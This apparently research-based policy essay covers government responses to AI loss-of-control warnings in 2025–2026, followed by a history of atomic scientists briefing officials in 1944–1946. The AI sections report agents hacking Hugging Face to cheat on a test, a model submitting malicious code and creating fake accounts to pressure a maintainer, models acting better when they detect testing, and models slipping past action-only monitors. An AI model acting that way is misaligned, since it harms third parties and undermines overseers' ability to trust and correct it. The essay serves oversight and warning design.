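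Briefers often ask for a group like this, with senior members, an assignment and a deadline. But the committee can only study and advise, and nothing in the act shows whose warning, if anyone's, prompted it.

### The Pentagon's preference for speed

About three weeks after the act became law, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy. In it, he asked staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't fully match what people want from it. He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and contracts that let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose.

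The strategy's drafters evidently knew about the control problem and judged that delay was worse. Describing the problem again to officials who share this view probably won't change their minds. It might help to dispute that judgment, for instance by explaining how a system that ignores its operators could lose a battle.

The Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law.

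According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer's ability to correct or restrict its model after delivery is also one of the few safeguards available against loss of control. Military planners reasonably don't want a supplier to be able to change a system in the middle of a war. A briefer who recommends off-switches should expect questions about who would control them.

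### Reviewing models before release

The government became more interested in checking new models after April 2026, when Anthropic confidentially released Mythos Preview, which had shown it could find critical software vulnerabilities. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* reports that President Trump put off signing an order on frontier models in May because the draft allowed a 90-day review, which he feared would help Chinese competitors. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and barred the government from requiring licences.

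The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a section on the secure deployment of frontier models. It gave 60-day assignments to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). Other provisions call for finding grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities and for hiring more cybersecurity specialists. Officials were mainly preparing for people using AI to attack computer networks.

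In April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili argued in a blog post for the Institute for Security and Technology that policymakers should see Mythos Preview as evidence about loss of control rather than misuse. The provisions on grants and hiring follow the misuse interpretation. Finding software flaws faster helps defend against any attacker, including an escaped AI, but it doesn't show whether a model will obey its developer.

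On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. He addressed it to fifteen senior officials, including the heads of the Pentagon, the CIA and the FBI, but not to the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

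A week later, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

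Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June directives as a more cautious stance from an administration that had placed relatively few restrictions on companies. Policy did move in that direction, at least for the most capable models. But both directives also call for faster adoption, and the president signed only after the review period was cut by two-thirds. Officials were willing to check models as long as the checks did not cause the United States to lose its lead.

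### The Super Intelligence Force

The government received a different type of warning on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. No human directed the attack, which the models carried out to cheat on a cybersecurity test. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known case of its kind.

The government's public response was to cooperate with the AI companies. On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI executives. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it.

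On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said its aim was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026, citing the force's announcement). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

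The force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover AI's risks to computer networks and essential services, its biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last subject puts loss of control on the official agenda, though "accountability" could also lead the advisers to consider who is liable when something goes wrong.

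The force's first case also involved control. An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, Stan reports, and the force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. The leaders apparently thought they should have been told sooner. But according to a White House account, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

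Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is responsible for the planned system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety restrictions). This would be awkward for Anthropic, which would be reporting such incidents to an official from the department that designated it a supply-chain risk. Aviation regulators often protect pilots who report their own mistakes, since people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. The force has so far stressed punishment, and its reporting system may need some similar protection to work.

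### The encryption case

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google warned the NSA and CAISI about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. This warning was more technical than the others, and the government seems to have responded with a more specific request.

Reports of the government's request differ slightly. VandeHei writes that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks before December. According to that report, the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

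On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field. But the reports of a request rely on unnamed sources, so the exact terms remain uncertain.

If the New York Times account is right, the government wanted fewer people to do the research and wanted to know what they found. VandeHei reports that one reason was fear that China could steal the research, since the labs handle their own security. A small team is easier to protect. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that only it and two companies understood. There is no public evidence that this potential benefit influenced the request, but outsiders cannot check, and a foreign government would wonder whether it did.

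At the start of December, the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and then issued detailed guidance. According to Faisal, the Financial Times attributes the warning to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic rather than to papers Anthropic had already released. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, and that all three were pleased with the guidance. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the weaknesses they had found and said that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

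The warning was unusually easy for the NSA to act on because newer encryption standards already existed, the agency's job includes protecting government codes, and it could tell organisations what to install. Loss of control of AI has no equivalent of those standards, so an official who accepts that warning must still work out what to tell people to do.

The case also brought some of the NSA's other work to light. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. This may well be safer than no review, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers look for signs that a model resists control or only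 for its usefulness to hackers. Campaigners for stronger checks may therefore be asking for some that already exist, without knowing which are missing.

### Testing and warning in Britain

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, publicly discussed loss of control in his annual speech on 16 October 2025. He spent most of the speech on terrorists and hostile states, including how both already use AI, but he also said MI5 needed to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight. He thought it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of harm, though he said he was not predicting a Hollywood plot.

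The speech shows that an intelligence chief can raise the subject without losing credibility. It is weaker evidence of action because McCallum announced no new unit, budget or power to address it. He did not attribute his concern to any particular briefing, and he had an expert source inside government, the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

The British government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when ministers put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It still studies loss of control, and in July 2026 it had an incident during one of its own tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Staff had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

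Staff then replayed the scenario, as the institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. This suggests that a model's stated opinion of an action poorly predicts whether it will take it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that someone was testing them, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

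British officials therefore have first-hand evidence, not just the word of a campaigner or a company. The government's public response has still been limited. In September, two months after the incident, it rejected an emergency kill switch, and the prime minister's later call for humans to keep control of AI was a statement of principle. Evidence from the government's own institute may be persuasive, but only ministers could order a company to stop, and they also have to consider jobs, investment and relations with Washington.

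### Turning signs into decisions

Officials could prepare for incidents like these by agreeing on what would count as a warning. Intelligence agencies have long done this for wars, with a method called indications and warning. Analysts start with the event they fear, such as an invasion, and work backwards to the steps an enemy would have to take first. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. An army on exercise needs little blood, so the move was a more informative sign of an invasion than extra tanks would have been.

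Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that governments and companies apply the method to loss of control. One of them, Steven Kelly, had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that would be worrying if it happened, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. Besides deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition, their indicators are:

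- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people operating the system
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that its developers did not intend
- drift, in which good behaviour gradually deteriorates after release

The method works less well for AI than for armies, because military analysts know roughly what an invasion requires, but nobody knows which steps must come before a loss of control. Researchers had also seen all seven behaviours by February, so an official learns very little from a new example of deception. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues deal with this by adding warning levels based on where a behaviour appears, how often, and whether it causes harm. OpenAI's July incident is a good test of these levels.

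| Level | What it requires | Whether the July incident fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere | No |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Fits where the incident began but not where it ended |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems in use, or several research findings about the same indicator | Probably the best fit |
| 3 | Several incidents in use that show a consistent pattern | No, since this was one incident |
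| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, and measurable harm | Perhaps in part, depending on how much harm the break-in did |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised and correction ineffective | No, since people detected and fixed the problem |

The judgements in the last column are open to argument, which is a problem for a system meant to produce quick decisions. They depend largely on whether an incident happened in "production", meaning in ordinary use. The models that attacked Hugging Face, submitted visa applications and sent malicious code to a software project were all being tested. A strict reader could keep all three incidents at level 1 because no customer was using the models, while a less strict one could see a consistent pattern across two developers and choose level 3. The stricter reading seems dangerous, because a lab's most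 capable model may spend months in testing before anyone outside the lab can use it.

If officials had agreed on a procedure before July, the response might have gone as follows. OpenAI notices the break-in and reports it to the government the same day. An analyst matches it to unauthorised resource acquisition, which includes gaining access beyond permitted limits, and rates it level 2. That rating automatically requires every other lab to search its records for similar behaviour and CAISI or the NSA to repeat the test in a sealed environment. If a second lab finds the same thing, the rating rises to level 3. The director of national intelligence then brings the president a decision that staff have already prepared, such as asking all frontier labs to disconnect their tests from the internet until someone can explain the failure.

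Most of this procedure did not exist in July. The force had not yet started on its reporting system, and the practitioners IST surveyed knew of no process for acting on a warning sign. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left practical responses to later publications, so their levels describe how worried to be but not what to do. The June export-control order forced a company to withdraw models, but it is unclear whether the same legal authority could stop an experiment inside an American lab.

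The signs may also become harder to see. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. A warning system that relies on models leaving evidence of their intentions could therefore report fewer signs even as the danger grows. Officials would need to check whether a fall in reports meant that models were behaving better or that monitors were missing more.

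### What seems to move officials

Agencies seem to act more readily on demonstrated cyber capability and reports from labs than on arguments about extinction. The June order came after a model proved able to find serious software flaws, and the NSA's December warning came after companies privately shared technical findings. More general arguments about future AI led, at most, to a study committee in Washington and a passage in a speech in London.

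The content of the decisions is better evidence for this than their timing. An order that funds vulnerability detection and gives the NSA a role is clearly a response to a cyber problem, whatever other warnings its drafters had heard. An official could support every measure on the American list without believing that AI could kill everyone.

But the type of evidence may not be the main reason. The agencies that receive cyber warnings already have staff, money and legal authority for cybersecurity, and the remedy is familiar. The July break-in helps separate these explanations because it was both a dramatic demonstration and a failure of control. If a demonstration were enough, strong measures should have followed quickly, but the task force came 75 days later and reportedly discussed no new rules at its first meeting. This suggests that a clear mandate and an available remedy also matter,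 though one incident isn't enough to be sure. The administration and the companies were also discussing secret measures in August, and these could have been much stronger than the public ones.

Models also became far more capable during this period, so officials might have acted more forcefully in late 2026 than in 2025 whatever kind of warning they received. Nobody knows how they would respond to an argument about extinction from the NSA's own mathematicians, because the people who usually make that argument have much less access and authority.

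The influence of outside briefers is even harder to establish. CNAS urged Washington on 27 July to take the OpenAI incident seriously, and the president announced his task force ten weeks later. But the White House had also heard from the companies, read the same news and negotiated an accord in the meantime, so the CNAS warning may not have prompted the announcement. VandeHei's informed guess is that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" helped to put Clayton in charge, which would make the task force partly a product of the government's own experience.

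Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thank Aaron Scher of MIRI for his help with their report on warning signs. Scher also co-wrote the research agenda that recommends a worldwide halt. A campaigner's ideas can therefore reach officials through a former White House official's report, which recommends monitoring instead of a ban. But no agency seems to have announced that it uses the report's warning levels, and no public evidence links any of the decisions of 2025 and 2026 to a briefing by an outside group.

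There was pressure to go faster at every stage. The Pentagon had ranked delay as the greater risk, the president shortened the review of new models because of China, and the task force's stated purpose was to keep America ahead. Even in the encryption case, where a pause had an obvious security benefit, the NSA quickly denied that it was slowing AI. A briefer who wants restraint from an American agency may do better to request something officials can defend as protecting the country's lead, such as securing a lab against theft. But each such request also makes the race easier to continue.

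Outside groups have a chance to advise the task force before its February deadline. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Many of them will probably urge it to take loss of control seriously, but it has already asked its science advisers about model control. It would be more useful to give the task force a detailed procedure for the next time a model escapes, including who receives the report and which orders would be lawful.

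## Atomic scientists and officials, 1944 to 1946

Physicists began warning the American and British governments about a nuclear arms race in the spring of 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test. They had advantages that most outside groups briefing officials on AI lack. They were helping to build the weapon, both governments already took it seriously, and a few of them could get a meeting with the president.

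### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. When he reached England, he learned how far the joint bomb project had progressed, and he soon began to think about what would happen after the war. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of 3 July 1944, in which he warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

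Bohr expected other industrial countries to build the bomb eventually, because physicists everywhere already knew the basic science and production would become easier. He thought only an international agreement could prevent a race, and no country could rely on such an agreement unless it could see inside the others' laboratories and factories. Governments would accept that much openness only if they had some trust in each other. In 1944 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies, so Bohr wanted them to start talking before the war ended and before anyone used the bomb. He hoped the shared danger would also help them agree on other matters.

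Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Bohr's 1944 proposals did not explain how control would work. Bohr added some detail in March 1945, including a standing committee of experts and international control over every major technical enterprise, military or industrial. This would have demanded a lot of any government, especially Stalin's.

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, and the meeting went badly. According to Physics World, Churchill asked his science adviser, Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), whether Bohr was talking about politics or physics. Churchill thought the new bomb was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs". According to johnw's *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, Bohr's son Aage, who was also there, recalled that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys".

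Bohr may have made things worse by being vague. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), written six days later, he feared that he had given the wrong impression of a confidential conversation in Washington. The letter praises the American laboratories, contrasts the physicists' firm knowledge with the alchemists' groping, and briefly mentions the problem of controlling the weapon. It never mentions the Soviet Union or asks Churchill to do anything.

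A clearer briefing would probably have failed as well, because Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to keep the bomb to themselves after the war. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes how he rebuffed initiatives from his own officials too. His refusal also limited Roosevelt, since under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 neither country could give information about the bomb to anyone else without the other's consent.

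Bohr saw Roosevelt on 26 August. Aage remembered that they talked for an hour and a half and that the president seemed taken with his father's ideas. But less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and signed a short aide-mémoire, or record of what they had agreed. In it they rejected the suggestion that the world be told about the project with a view to international control, and said that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration", be used against Japan.

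In the third point of *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". (Tube Alloys was the British code name for the project.) Churchill later gave the American secretary of war a copy, which the State Department published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The copy is dated 18 September, but a note in the margin corrects this to the 19th. The published version replaces the point about Bohr with a row of dots.

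Some of this suspicion came from the way Bohr had reached the president. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, had pressed for the meeting, although he had no official role in the project. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime scientific research, was called to the White House on 22 September. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Roosevelt wanted to know whether people trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had found out about the bomb. Yet Bohr had told Churchill in May that Frankfurter was passing on the president's thoughts. Either Roosevelt was concealing something from Bush, or Frankfurter had overstated the president's interest.

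Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr, but Bush badly misunderstood what Bohr wanted. He believed Bohr proposed to threaten Germany with the bomb and then let Britain and the United States use their control of it to keep the peace. The second part resembles Churchill's plan and is nearly the opposite of Bohr's. Bush was one of the best-informed people in Washington, so other officials may well have misunderstood Bohr even more.

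### Bush, Conant and the official route

Bush already shared Bohr's worry. He and James Conant, the president of Harvard and another senior manager of wartime science, thought an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviet Union to develop its own bomb in secret. At the White House meeting, Roosevelt talked at length about sharing the bomb with Britain after the war. Bush felt he couldn't object with Cherwell in the room.

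The next day, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he and Conant were technical advisers and had no duty to advise the president on foreign relations. Unlike Gladstone AI nearly eighty years later, he knew which office to approach. He decided to tell the people who did have that duty to insist on advising Roosevelt, even if he did not ask.

Bush went to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and described their conversation in a second memorandum to Conant, dated 25 September in Atomic Archive's copy. Bush said that the president's approach might lead to a clash with Russia in perhaps twenty years, and Stimson seemed to agree with much of what he said. But Stimson was very pessimistic about getting Roosevelt to concentrate on the subject for long enough. He welcomed Bush's offer to draft a brief statement, and thought they should try even if the only result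 was to complete the record.

In the memorandum they delivered on 30 September 1944, Bush and Conant warned that other countries could catch up within three or four years and that much more powerful hydrogen bombs might follow. They recommended sharing scientific information with all countries, while keeping manufacturing and military details secret at first. Under their proposal, an international organisation would have access to laboratories, factories and military sites throughout the world.

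The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, an official history, reports that neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt. Bohr had at least spoken to Roosevelt, despite a vaguer plan and an improper introduction. Bush kept trying to influence policy indirectly. According to *Biological Warfare* (2012), he and Conant worked openly on controls for biological weapons, privately aiming to test ideas they would later recommend for the bomb.

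Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and his successor, Harry Truman, knew very little about the project. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed him on 25 April. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) expected the United States to have a weapon within four months that could destroy a city. He added that the United States could not remain the only country able to build one.

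Groves brought his own report. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, argued that if America continued to lead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of world peace would improve. The new president heard on the same day that the lead could not last and that keeping it would make the country safer. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, but they support different policies.

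In early May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials that included Bush and Conant, to advise on the use of the bomb and on policy after the war. This was an important gain because it put the subject on the government's agenda. But Roosevelt had not shown the Hyde Park aide-mémoire to his advisers, so American officials were planning without knowing what he had agreed to. Truman had never heard of the document, and Stimson eventually had to ask the British for a photocopy.

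Stimson told the committee that the bomb might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" or a means of securing peace. Bush and Conant expected a Soviet bomb within a few years, while Groves thought it would take twenty. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee largely followed Byrnes, tentatively deciding to keep American superiority while seeking political agreements with Moscow.

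The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The most important forecast was when this would happen, and Bush and Conant had been far closer than Groves. Their accuracy did not help them in 1945 because nobody could check the forecasts yet.

### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The next day, the physicist and Nobel laureate Arthur Compton reported on the committee's work to his staff at the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Seven staff members, led by James Franck, also a Nobel laureate, quickly wrote a reply.

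In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) first consider how the United States might protect itself without an agreement. Secrecy would work for only a few years, since foreign physicists knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some. Having more bombs than an enemy would not prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt a weaker enemy to strike first. The only defence left would be dispersing the country's major cities and industries, which the scientists mention mainly to show how bad the alternatives to an agreement were.

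The scientists concluded that the United States needed an international agreement, and that lack of trust was the only obstacle to one. They thought other countries would be unlikely to trust a government that had built the atomic bomb in secret and used it without warning. They proposed to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If the United Nations and the American public then approved, the United States could still use the bomb on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum.

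Franck and colleagues also argued that if an agreement was impossible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb. An arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and every month of delay would give American factories time to increase their lead. Even an official who cared only about military advantage therefore had a reason to hesitate. They allowed an exception if Congress might not keep paying for the work without seeing results.

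The argument was carefully built, but it arrived ten days after the committee's recommendation. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him Stimson was out of town. Franck left it with one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a note criticising the scientists for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Compton also thought that if the bomb was not used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like.

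On 16 June the Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, wrote that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Compton had run the laboratory that produced the objection, criticised it in a covering note and helped to write the advice that went against it. The panel considered whether a demonstration would end the war, while Franck and colleagues were mainly asking how using the bomb would affect the chances of an agreement afterwards.

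Stimson may never have read the report. However, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) lists a memorandum of 26 June in which Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him. Stimson at least had the chance to consider them, so the scientists' failure was probably not due to one unhelpful aide alone.

The critics and the panel agreed that the government should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and on 21 June the Interim Committee recommended that Truman do so at the coming summit in Potsdam. On 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but said nothing about atomic energy or future talks. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Truman's remark barely met the committee's recommendation and had none of the effect the scientists had hoped for.

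In a last attempt, Leo Szilard, one of the report's contributors, gathered almost 70 signatures in Chicago for *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July. The petition asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Truman never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

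### What the scientists won in Congress

Once the public knew about the bomb, scientists no longer had to rely on a few officials. In October 1945, the War Department's supporters in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers help run atomic energy and would have imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but many younger scientists thought it would leave the army in charge and stifle research.

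Groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos sent members to Washington to explain the physics to legislators and reporters. In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It now briefs policymakers on AI. The Chicago group also started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with Eugene Rabinowitch, the main drafter of the Franck Report, as an editor. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and the scientists campaigned for it.

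Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put the bomb project's factories and laboratories under five civilian commissioners, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. Within a year, the scientists had defeated a bill that the army and their own most senior colleagues supported.

They were much less successful on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 had alarmed Congress, and the final act treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. Some breaches were punishable by death. The act also barred the United States from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The commission would continue to make bombs, and a military committee would advise it.

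Public opinion helps explain the difference. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* cites polls from September 1945 in which about 70% of the public, and over 90% of the members of Congress questioned, opposed sharing atomic secrets. Civilian control was compatible with that view, and Congress and the president could establish it by themselves, whereas preventing an arms race required the Soviet Union to agree.

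### Oppenheimer and the plan for international ownership

At Potsdam, Stimson had doubted that the United States could share control of atomic energy with a police state. By 11 September 1945 he had changed his mind and was urging Truman to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop work on weapons if the Soviets did the same. He warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only increase their distrust.

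The cabinet discussed Stimson's plan on 21 September, his last day in office. Members mostly debated whether to give away the secret of the bomb, which was not the core of the proposal. His successor, Robert Patterson, supported the plan, but Truman never fully committed himself. In November Truman instead adopted a plan by Bush. It included the exchange of scientific information and the inspections that Bush and Conant had proposed fourteen months earlier, but the negotiations would be at the United Nations. Stimson had warned against that because he expected the Soviets to take little interest in a proposal that emerged from a large conference.

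The government now needed a detailed position, so on 7 January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, their chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Chester Barnard was a telephone executive, Harry Winne an engineer at General Electric and Charles Thomas a chemist at Monsanto. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and he began by teaching the others the physics they needed.

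Because of what they learned, they moved away from the obvious solution, a treaty that banned bombs and sent inspectors to check compliance. A chain reaction has to start with uranium, so a country without uranium could not make a bomb. But the plants that turn uranium into reactor fuel can also make the explosive for a weapon. A country that ran such plants for peaceful purposes would always be fairly close to having a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions.

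The consultants therefore proposed that no country should own the dangerous parts of the industry. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, assigned these parts to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own and run the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. It would also do its own research, so that its staff would understand the technology as well as anyone trying to evade them. Countries could still run power stations and laboratories under licence, using fuel from the authority.

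This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, a secret national mine would be a violation whatever the owner said it was for. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large head start in the race if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

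The plan depended on "denatured" fuel that would supposedly be useless for weapons, but this was wrong, or at least too optimistic. The Franck Report had also mentioned the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible, though people believed it was at the time. Questions arose almost as soon as the State Department published the report on 28 March. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves called together leading scientists from the bomb project to examine how much safety denaturing would provide. The other consultants had not been in a good position to challenge Oppenheimer on such a point.

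Even so, this was the most successful briefing of the period. Businessmen and a public administrator worked on the subject for about two months and had to produce a policy. Their plan was more radical than most diplomats would have dared to suggest, and Acheson's committee, which included Groves, endorsed it. Few officials briefed on AI have either that much time or that clear an assignment.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

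On 17 March, the day the committee sent the plan to Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present American policy at the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a messenger for other people's ideas, and he spent several months revising the plan.

Baruch's main change was to call for swift and certain penalties for violations, which no country could block with its veto in the Security Council. The consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of punishment so as not to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats penalties as the one major difference between the two plans.

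Zaidi and Dafoe also find that Baruch left much of the mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would license or inspect, and that he required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States gave up anything of similar value. The Americans could then have learned where the Soviet uranium was, abandoned the process and kept their bombs.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss enforcement. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before it could check on other countries.

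That July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December, ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the abstentions were enough to defeat it.

### Three explanations for the failure

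Critics of American policy blame Baruch's terms for the plan's failure. He asked the Soviet Union to reveal its resources and give up its veto, while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified time. The criticism is fair, but gentler terms might also have failed. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, too, the United States would have kept making bombs until the international authority existed.

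Others point to Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

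The Soviet position did move a little, so the Department of Energy's claim that neither side showed any inclination to change its position is a little too strong. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to his superiors that the Soviets looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved it two days later. Still, the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the veto applied, and Stalin may only have wanted a better argument for the public debate.

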